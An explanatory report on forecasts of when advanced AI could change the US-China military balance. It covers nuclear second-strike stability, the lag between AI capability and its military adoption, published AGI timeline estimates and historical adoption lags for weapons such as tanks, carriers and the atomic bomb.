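# Forecasts of when advanced AI will transform the military balance between great powers

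## What does it mean for AI to shift the military balance?

The military balance between two states is their relative ability to win particular wars against each other, or to deter them. Governments, defence researchers, professional forecasters and AI risk researchers have published estimates of when AI might change that balance between the great powers, mostly meaning the United States and China. The earliest dates fall in the late 2020s and the latest are several decades away. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and how fast armed forces will adopt it, and partly because they are dating different events that they describe in similar words.

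### A balance belongs to a particular war

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) defines power as a state's relative capability to get what it wants in international affairs, and reports that generations of analysts have looked for a universal measure of it without success. Counting ships, warheads or computer chips does not provide one. Japan in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that challenged the American one in wartime. An army that excels in high-intensity battle may do badly against insurgents. So the claim that one country "will overtake" another militarily has no definite meaning unless it specifies where the war takes place, who joins in, and what each side is trying to achieve.

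The Pentagon calls this kind of comparison net assessment. The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), which sets out that official's duties, defines it as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political and economic factors behind nations' relative military capability. Under the directive, assessments should cover trends and future prospects as well as present standing, and include comparisons by region or mission where relevant.

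Because the military balance is relative, both sides can improve enormously without shifting it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) uses illustrative figures of $1 million for an attacker's missile and $10 million for the interceptor that stops it. If AI made everything ten times cheaper for both sides, the missile would cost $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million. Each state could buy ten times as much, and a war between them would be far more destructive, but the defender would still spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent. The balance shifts if only one side's costs fall. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, the attacker would have to spend ten dollars for every dollar the defender spent, and could no longer afford the contest.

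A technology that reaches both sides at the same time can also shift the balance if the two sides depend on different things. Daniels and Chang point out that major innovations change the value of what states already own. Modern navies made oceans less effective as a defense, which hurt countries that had relied on an ocean more than countries that never had one.

### Useful, war-changing, decisive

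People use phrases such as "AI will transform warfare" for three events that could lie decades apart.

Military usefulness is the easiest threshold to reach. It means that AI helps armed forces do something better, faster or more cheaply, which has already happened. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran while it was in dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that AI is useful to a military, but very weak evidence about a war between the United States and China, because Iran is not a peer of the United States and a tool can save planners a great deal of work without changing who wins.

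A balance shift is a change large enough to alter the likely outcome of a specified war, or what either side could coerce the other into accepting. One test is to run the same net assessment with and without the AI and see whether the result changes. The most extreme shift of this kind is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls "subnuclear dominance". A state with, say, a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's critical infrastructure might subdue adversaries across much of the world but still be deterred by their nuclear weapons.

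A decisive advantage removes that last limit, so one state could defeat or disarm a peer, including its nuclear forces, with acceptable losses. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "strategic monopoly", and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a "decisive military advantage". The most common term is "decisive strategic advantage", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces through the writing of people who expect very powerful AI. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that such an advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Pimpale gives the most exact definition in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, where a state has the advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

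### Why nuclear weapons set the last bar so high

A nuclear-armed state can lose a conventional war and still destroy the winner. It is protected by a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways an attacker could remove that ability: destroy the entire arsenal in one blow, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to intercept the surviving missiles. While none of these works, even a very large military advantage has limited use. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, yet the United States still cannot push Russia far on issues over which Russia would risk nuclear war.

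The attacker has almost no room for error. In a conventional naval campaign, a system that found 95 per cent of the enemy's ships would nearly decide the outcome. But if the targets are ten missile submarines, and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). Even at 99 per cent reliability, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to hit the missile silos and truck-mounted launchers at the same moment.

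Nobody can rehearse such an attack either, because a trial run against a rival's real command network might look like the start of the war. Killing the leadership may not be enough, because British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch a retaliatory strike automatically. The defender's countermeasures can be crude and cheap. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, decoy vehicles and launchers that drive faster.

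Pimpale thinks these obstacles are easier to overcome than they look. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, so an AI lead that cut the cost of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors by a factor of ten could make one affordable by the mid-2030s. The leading country would have to turn cheap engineering into very large quantities of finished hardware, and its rival would have to stay behind throughout. At Pimpale's illustrative prices, a tenfold saving only brings the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile. The example in which the defender has a large cost advantage assumes a hundredfold saving.

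Strategists also disagree about how complete a disarming strike must be. Under the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves almost nothing, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The "damage limitation" school, whose approach has long been American policy, holds that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses in this way can make more believable threats. If that school is right, AI that could find most of a rival's missiles would shift the balance through coercion alone, even if it fell well short of providing a decisive advantage. Even a true monopoly might go unused, as it did when the United States was the only nuclear power for some years and did not attack the Soviet Union.

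### Speed, lead and lag

Forecasts of a decisive advantage nearly always depend on AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary, and stricter ones lead to later forecast dates. In its charts, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses the term only for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of these tasks. Takeoff is the period when AI that automates AI research drives rapid further progress. In the fastest takeoff scenarios, systems go from below human level to far above it within weeks.

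The speed of AI takeoff matters because a military advantage lasts only until a rival matches it. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear retaliation. If gains were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), also contrasts gradual with abrupt improvement, and adds an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity. Spiky AI could conceivably shift the military balance even if it fell short of AGI.

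A lead is how much earlier one state reaches a capability, or fields it, than its rival, and these two leads can differ a great deal. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, which is a lead in reaching a capability. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months could be decisive if superhuman AI followed quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

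A new AI model improves a military only after an adoption lag, the time from when a capability exists to when armed forces use it at a scale that affects the outcome of a war. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. Winter-Levy made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview. Testing and new doctrine generally take much longer than a technical breakthrough, especially when mistakes could start a nuclear war. A state that adopts AI more slowly than its rival can lose its lead. If the state in front needs five years to field a system and its rival needs four, a seven-month lead in models becomes a five-month deficit in the field.

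Historians and defence planners call the largest changes of this kind revolutions in military affairs (RMAs). In *Cavalry to Computer*, Krepinevich (1994) argues that an RMA requires four elements: new technology, military systems built with it, new ways of operating, and changes in organisation. By that standard, a better AI model supplies only part of the first. Krepinevich found that past transitions took anywhere from about fifteen to about fifty years.

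### Four kinds of date

A year given in a document about AI and war may be a forecast, part of a scenario, a target or a planning assumption, and each needs to be questioned in a different way.

A forecast gives a date or a probability that events can prove wrong. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His estimate assumes that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Forecasters also revise their estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

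A scenario describes one possible path in detail, and its author need not think that path likely. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents this scenario as a recommendation. Readers often mistake a scenario's year for a forecast. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the same group had to explain in January 2026 that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027, the year in the title of its best-known scenario.

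A target is something an institution intends to achieve. For example, the US Navy aims to finish its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A planning assumption is something an institution takes as given in order to plan. The Navy plans to keep the Columbia class in service until late in the century, which makes sense only if submarines stay hard to find for that long. Pruet and colleagues show how AI could undermine this assumption. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century's worth of advances. Detection science would then be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarines' service, before the last of the twelve had made its first deployment.

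### The dates in print

The earliest dates come from scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives in the late 2020s and military consequences follow quickly. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, so roughly 2029 to 2031, if the trends that many leaders of AI companies count on continue, though other researchers are more sceptical. That estimate is for the technology itself, and its military effects would come later. Pimpale's mid-2030s date is for the means to carry out a disarming nuclear strike. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond, which would keep a decisive advantage out of reach for at least that long. The defence analyst Paul Scharre expects AI's effect on warfare to unfold over decades, as did Daniels and Chang, who were writing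 in 2021 about national power in general.

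## How does a date for advanced AI become a date for a military shift?

A forecast of AGI in 2029 is not yet a forecast of a balance shift. Between the two lie the years a state spends designing systems that use the AI, producing them in quantity and reorganising its forces around them. For a single state, the sum looks like this:

fielding date = capability date + design + production + reorganisation − overlap

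Overlap is the time during which stages run at the same time, as when a factory builds early units while engineers are still finishing the design. AI may also shorten each stage, so each duration should be the time a state would need with AI's help.

The balance shifts only if one state finishes well before its rival. How early is early enough depends on the war: a few months might do for a surprise attack on a rival's networks but would be far too short for a long blockade. A second sum gives the gap between the two states:

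lead in the field = lead in capability + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag

If AGI arrives five years later than expected for both sides and nothing else changes, the military shift also comes five years later, but the two sides still turn AGI into military power in the same order. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the arrival of AGI by years and still correctly predict who gains from it.

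### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not predictions. Suppose the leading state gets the AI it needs at the start of 2029. It then spends two years designing new systems, three producing them and three reorganising, one stage after another. It finishes at the start of 2037.

Now suppose AI cuts the three stages to 0.5, 1.5 and 2 years. The leader finishes at the start of 2033, four years sooner. Design time falls by three quarters but reorganisation time by only a third, so reorganisation now accounts for half of the total time. The date therefore depends more on what Danzig called assimilation as engineering gets faster.

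The rival gets the same capability a year later, at the start of 2030, but needs only two and a half years to field it, perhaps because it copies the leader's design or has idle factories and fewer old systems to replace. It finishes in mid-2032, six months before the leader. The second sum gives the same answer: 1 + 2.5 − 4 = −0.5 years. But six months leaves little time to exploit a new force, so both militaries might change enormously while the balance between them hardly moved.

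The stages also differ by weapon. Cyberweapons are software and can be copied almost instantly, so a forecaster considering cyberattacks can reasonably put the military date within a year of the capability date. A forecaster considering thousands of underwater drones has to allow time to manufacture them.

### When the capability arrives

Published forecasts give dates for different kinds of AI. The AI Futures Project's earliest milestone is the "automated coder", when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A later milestone is AGI, which the group defines strictly, as AI that matches top experts. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI more loosely, as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative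 models, then looked for shortages of computing power, data or new methods that would rule out an early date. They reviewed sources only up to November 2025, so their forecast doesn't account for progress in 2026.

The heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates. Gettel (2026), in *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AGI may be one or two years away and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it may be two to four. Gettel also notes that such people have commercial incentives. Metaculus, which pools forecasts from the public, had a later median in September 2026, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog.

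| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI matching top experts | Median November 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
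| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AGI, looser definition | 2030 to 2040, possibly earlier |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI, the site's definition | Median February 2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median date for an automated coder forward by about a year and a half in a single update. If the adoption stages stayed the same, any military date based on those medians would have moved by the same amount.

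The AI Futures Project's model relied at the time on "time horizons", a measure from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human would need. In early 2026, the time horizons of new models kept to the faster recent trend, and the project's forecasters lowered their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, a judgement that no measurement could settle.

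Lifland thinks the necessary horizon is 125 years of work, which is 125 times Kokotajlo's figure. When the AI Futures Project put Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's version of the model, with Lifland's doubling time already in place, the date moved only fourteen months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because growth in the model is so fast.

By August the group preferred to forecast from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. In the full model, growth can speed up, and the median date by this method was October 2027, with a 10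 to 90 per cent range from November 2026 to May 2031. A reader copied the median and range from the AI Futures Project's interactive site.

The uplift method's weak point is its starting value. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same simple calculation gives a date of spring 2030. Extrapolations from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue gave dates close to the uplift method's, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

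### METR's evidence that progress has sped up

All these forecasts predate the best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment.

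The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

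Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* offers some outside support for faster progress in general. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is a different cause from AI doing AI research, and a one-time improvement in method does not necessarily lead to further acceleration.

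If the feedback is real and keeps compounding, the dates in the table are too late. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. Two weeks later the defence press carried similar warnings from experts (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts events several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. In August the AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The two assessments rest on different evidence, since METR studied research at one company and the AI Futures Project graded a broad set of its own predictions.

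METR's result is for "well-specified tasks", and that limit matters a great deal for a military forecast. Unlike a benchmark question, the question of how a navy should fight with a thousand unmanned boats has no known answer that a computer can check. METR is uncertain how far its result carries over to wider abilities.

### An automated coder is not a superintelligence

An automated coder would transform software engineering inside an AI company but might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste" and treats its automation as a separate stage. Superintelligence comes after that, once AI researchers have improved AI well beyond human level.

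Forecasters also disagree about the length of this gap. With Kokotajlo's settings from April 2026, the model projected one year between an automated coder and superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, the gap lengthened to 1.75 years when the only change was to use Lifland's slower rate for how AI improves at research taste. In August the group lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because a better training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it.

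An earlier date for the automated coder can even go with a later date for AI at the level of top experts. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's spring update expected the first a little sooner than Lifland did and the second later. Anyone who dates a military shift from the arrival of the automated coder is assuming that takeoff will be short, or that the weapon in question does not need superintelligence.

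It may also be hard to tell when the first milestone has been reached. A reader objected that no company will ever have to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, so people could disagree about whether the automated coder had arrived and have no way to settle it. One of the forecasters accepted the point and asked for a better definition.

A forecast can make the opposite error, and date the shift too late, if it assumes that military development starts only once superintelligence exists. Engineers can begin designing with the models they have, and a navy can order hulls before the software that will steer them exists. Work done before the capability date counts as overlap in the first sum and brings the fielding date forward.

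### How far AI can shorten the stages

In the illustrative example, design time fell from two years to six months. Cotra's analysis of the METR result gives some idea of how much AI that would take, because it distinguishes how fast researchers work from how fast research advances.

In this analysis, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth in compute did not accelerate, so the whole doubling had to come from methods improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic staff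 informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

So a tenfold gain in the speed of thinking and typing may have only doubled the speed of progress. Prototypes, test ranges and sea trials play the same role in weapons design as experiment compute does in AI research. If they matter as much as engineers' labour, engineers would have to work sixteen times as fast to cut a two-year design stage to six months. Working ten times as fast would cut it to seven or eight months.

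That assumes extra labour can partly make up for slow trials, which it may not. Thomas Kwa considers a stricter case for software, in which coding cannot substitute for the rest of the work. If the rest took half the time before, even infinitely fast coding can only double output. In the example, design would then take at least a year, which moves the leader's date from the start of 2033 to the middle of that year. Production and reorganisation probably involve more work that AI does not speed up, since machine tools, crews and exercises take time that better analysis does not remove.

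### What happens when the inputs are ranges

A single date such as 2033 doesn't show the uncertainty behind it. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2034, a span that includes both Kokotajlo's November 2028 and Metaculus's February 2033. Suppose also that the adoption lag is anywhere from four to eight years, the two totals in the illustrative example. The fielding date then falls between 2032 and 2042, with a median of 2037 and an 80 per cent chance of being between early 2034 and late 2039.

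The order of finishing is uncertain too. Give both states a lag of four to eight years, drawn independently, and give the leader a one-year lead in capability:

- The leader fields the system at least two years before its rival in 28 per cent of cases.
- It finishes first, but by less than two years, in 44 per cent.
- The rival finishes first in the remaining 28 per cent, though it is two or more years ahead in only 3 per cent.

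If exploiting the new force takes two years, the most likely outcome is that neither side will lead for long enough to do it. This assumes that the two states' lags are independent. Two states working on the same engineering problem will probably be slow or fast together, and the more closely their lags match, the closer the leader's military lead will be to its original one-year lead.

Real forecasts are also lopsided. One of Kokotajlo's August projections for a "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone beyond the automated coder, had a 10 per cent point of April 2027, a median of November 2028 and a 90 per cent point of September 2036, according to figures quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project. The 10 per cent point is nineteen months before the median, and the 90 per cent point is nearly eight years after it. Adding a fixed lag to the median ignores that long late tail. Halstead widened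 his own forecast for a similar reason. The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, and he cut both by about ten points because they seemed too confident.

### Submarines and a century of science in a decade

In a thought experiment about undersea sensing, Pruet and colleagues assume that progress in detection science speeds up tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The Columbia-class submarines are due to retire around 2080, but detection science would reach the level otherwise expected that year by 2035, before all twelve boats had made their first deployment.

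The Navy would have difficulty adapting because it settles a submarine's hull and machinery, which largely determine how quiet the boat is, years before it goes to sea. It can refit a boat later, but it cannot redesign one every year to keep up with ten years' worth of new detection methods. If submarines became easy to find, the United States would have to rely more on silos and bombers for its second strike, or find new ways to hide them.

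How soon this happens depends heavily on the multiplier. If sensing advanced three times as fast as normal instead of ten, the science would reach its 2080 level in late 2046. At twice the normal speed, it would reach that level in 2055, when the boats would be well into their service. METR's twofold figure is for AI models' scores on benchmarks, so it does not support any particular multiplier for oceanography.

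The tenfold figure has to cover all sensing research, including expeditions and trials at sea. If AI cannot speed up work that takes a tenth of the time today, total progress stays below tenfold however fast the rest becomes. The experiment also assumes that a century of ordinary progress would be enough to find submarines reliably. It might not be, because seawater blocks radio and light within a short distance, and more research will not change that.

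Pruet and colleagues give a date for the scientific advances, which a navy would still have to turn into sensors spread across an ocean. With the four-year adoption lag from the illustrative example, advances that arrived in 2035 would be in use in 2039.

The same AI could also help submarines hide, through quieter propulsion, better decoys and less predictable patrol routes. Submarines would become vulnerable only if sensing improved faster than hiding. Pruet and colleagues say that they avoid predicting timelines, and they offer the case as a reason for planners to find out when AI will accelerate military science. If AI made the oceans transparent to both sides at once, the state that kept more of its warheads at sea would lose more.

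## How long did earlier military technologies take to change the balance?

Forecasters who don't want to guess the adoption lag usually estimate it from history. In five well-known cases, military technologies took between 6 and 41 years from invention to have their first clear effect on a contest between great powers, with a median of 26. Only the atomic bomb had a lag within the four to eight years assumed in the illustrative example.

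| Technology | Invention | First use in war | First effect on a great-power contest | Lag from invention | Lag with other start and end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways and rifles | 1825 | 1859 | 1866 | 41 years | 25 to 45 years |
| Tank | 1915 | 1916 | 1940 | 25 years | 3 to 25 years |
| Aircraft carrier | 1910 | 1918 | 1941 | 31 years | 22 to 32 years |
| Atomic bomb | 1939 | 1945 | 1945 | 6 years | 3 to 21 years |
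| Precision weapons with stealth | 1965 | 1968 | 1991 | 26 years | 10 to 48 years |

### How the choice of dates changes the answer

The railway case spans 41 years, from 1825, when the first public steam line opened in England, to 1866, when Prussia moved its forces by rail, armed its infantry with breech-loading rifles and defeated Austria. France had already sent an army to Italy by train in 1859. Krepinevich takes the American Civil War as the main example, but that was not a contest between great powers. The lag is 25 years if counted from 1841, when Prussia adopted the breech-loading rifle, and 45 years if counted from 1825 to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

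The tank's lag depends almost entirely on which event is chosen as the end point. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a success. Counting the tank's contribution to the Allied victories of 1918 as its first effect gives a lag of three years. The end point in the table is the fall of France in 1940, when armoured forces first decided a campaign between great powers.

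An aeroplane first took off from a ship in 1910, a British carrier launched a raid in 1918, and Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Carrier aviation took 22 years to change the balance if we count from the first flat-decked carrier, in 1918, to the British raid on the Italian fleet at Taranto in 1940, or 32 years if we count from the first take-off to the Battle of Midway in 1942.

The atomic bomb's timeline starts in 1939, when scientists around the world recognised that such a weapon was possible (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). The full American programme began in 1942, three years before Hiroshima. Krepinevich's estimate of roughly fifteen years covers not only the bomb but also ballistic missiles and the new doctrine and organisations that went with them. Counted from 1945, that period ends in about 1960.

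Precision weapons combined with stealth are the hardest case to assign a date to, because no two great powers have fought a war with them. American engineers first tested laser-guided bombs in 1965, and American aircraft used them in Vietnam from 1968. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency and the US Air Force began a programme to make aircraft almost invisible to radar. The table ends in January 1991, when the resulting F-117s struck Baghdad undetected, although Iraq was not a great power.

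Soviet theorists had reacted much earlier. According to the foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), American analysts noticed in the mid to late 1970s that the Soviet military thought a period of major change in warfare had begun. If that belief made the Soviet Union easier to deter, the balance shifted only about ten years after the first laser-guided bomb. If the count instead starts with the radio-guided bombs Germany used in 1943 and still ends in 1991, the shift took 48 years.

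The median lag is 10 years using the shortest lag from each row of the table, and 32 years using the longest. Forecasters who agree on the facts can therefore cite historical lags that differ by a factor of three.

The effect of a new weapon may also become visible only when a war breaks out. No great powers were fighting at sea in 1935, so carriers had no opportunity to sink a rival's battle fleet. Germany formed its first panzer divisions that year, five years before it used them to defeat France. The end dates for tanks and carriers are therefore probably later than the actual shifts in the military balance. However, Krepinevich notes that navies accepted the change from wood and sail to steel and turbines without a major war to prove its value.

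AI's starting point is even less clear. Counting 26 years from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 gives 2038, while counting from an AGI that arrives in 2029 gives 2055. The later date assumes that armed forces learn nothing useful from the weaker AI that comes first.

### Why a working weapon was not enough

New technology is usually the easiest of Krepinevich's four elements for rivals to obtain. Much of the delay comes from the other three: systems, ways of fighting and organisation. At Cambrai the British had the technology, but their tanks broke down, their aircraft carried few bombs and their radios had a short range.

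By 1940 neither side was ahead on those engineering problems. British and French armoured forces roughly matched Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But Germany had also worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together and had built the divisions to do it, and it conquered France in six weeks.

The other Allies then copied the method. By the end of the war they were fighting the same way with far more tanks and aircraft, according to a Lawfare review of Krepinevich's later work. Germany defeated France before the French had time to adapt, but the Soviet Union survived the first attack, and Germany's lead did not last long enough to defeat it.

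Armed forces also adopt some uses of a technology faster than others. In the American Civil War, both sides soon made good use of railways and the telegraph, which let commanders do familiar things faster. Rifled guns meant that the familiar massed attack brought ruinous casualties, but generals took years to accept this. By 1864, General Sherman's Union soldiers were throwing away their bayonets but keeping their shovels to dig trenches.

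An essay from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument about aircraft carriers. The American and Japanese navies both had excellent ships and aircraft, and the essay says the Americans gained a decisive advantage from how they organised and used theirs. The effect of organisation is hard to separate from that of production, because Japan's economy was, by Krepinevich's estimate, less than a fifth the size of America's. France in 1940 is better evidence for the importance of organisation, since the two sides' equipment was so similar.

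Reorganising does not always help. Kuo (2021) develops a theory of harmful military innovation and tests it on British armour between the world wars and in the desert campaigns that followed. Britain was the first country to use tanks, and Krepinevich thinks it was dominant in mechanised warfare at the start of the interwar years. Its early start gave it more time to experiment but did not guarantee that it would choose the right way to fight.

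### The cost of adopting a weapon

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some innovations spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. The theory focuses on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, goes through the main cases.

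Carriers require both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. A navy has to buy the ships and aircraft, train aircrew and command its fleet in a new way. Most countries decided not to compete, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other states' carriers instead. Suicide bombing is cheap but difficult for an established organisation to adopt. Al-Qaeda used it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

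The theory also helps explain how a newcomer can gain from a change the leader started. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made all older battleships less valuable, and Britain owned more of them than any other country. Germany had a much smaller old fleet to replace. By 1910 its building programme had partly offset the British advantage.

Organisational flexibility is hard to measure, which is a weakness of the theory. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age as a stand-in for it, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that the group's size would be better. Unless researchers settle on a measure beforehand, they can always decide that an organisation was inflexible because it failed to adopt the weapon.

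### Why the atomic bomb was fast

The atomic bomb was expensive but required little reorganisation, so in Horowitz's theory states with enough money could adopt it. The United States spent about $2 billion on a single programme that had one goal, more than 100,000 workers and priority access to scarce materials. The B-29 bomber, developed in a separate and even more expensive programme, could carry the bomb with modifications, and its crew flew a mission much like those they already knew. A few crude bombs were enough to matter immediately, unlike the few crude tanks used in 1916.

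Even so, the advantage took time to build and did not last long. According to official figures released later, the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the American programme, tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The American stockpile passed 100 around the time the monopoly ended. A state that develops a new weapon first must therefore build enough of those weapons before its rival catches up, and the United States barely had time to do so.

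Germany also took four years to begin offsetting the *Dreadnought*. Krepinevich finds no prolonged monopoly in any military revolution of the past two centuries. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* studies radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and examines how politics, industrial and scientific resources, security and the integration of new systems affect the duration of such advantages.

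### Electricity as a model for AI

AI may have more in common with electricity than with a bomb or a tank. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver most of their benefit only after people invent other things to go with them. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

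Ding and Dafoe call the effect of a general-purpose technology on armed forces a general-purpose military transformation. It comes slowly, through many improvements, some of them mundane, and through higher civilian industrial output. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radios by 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Submarines, which had few uses outside war, spread much faster. The first modern one entered the US Navy in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them.

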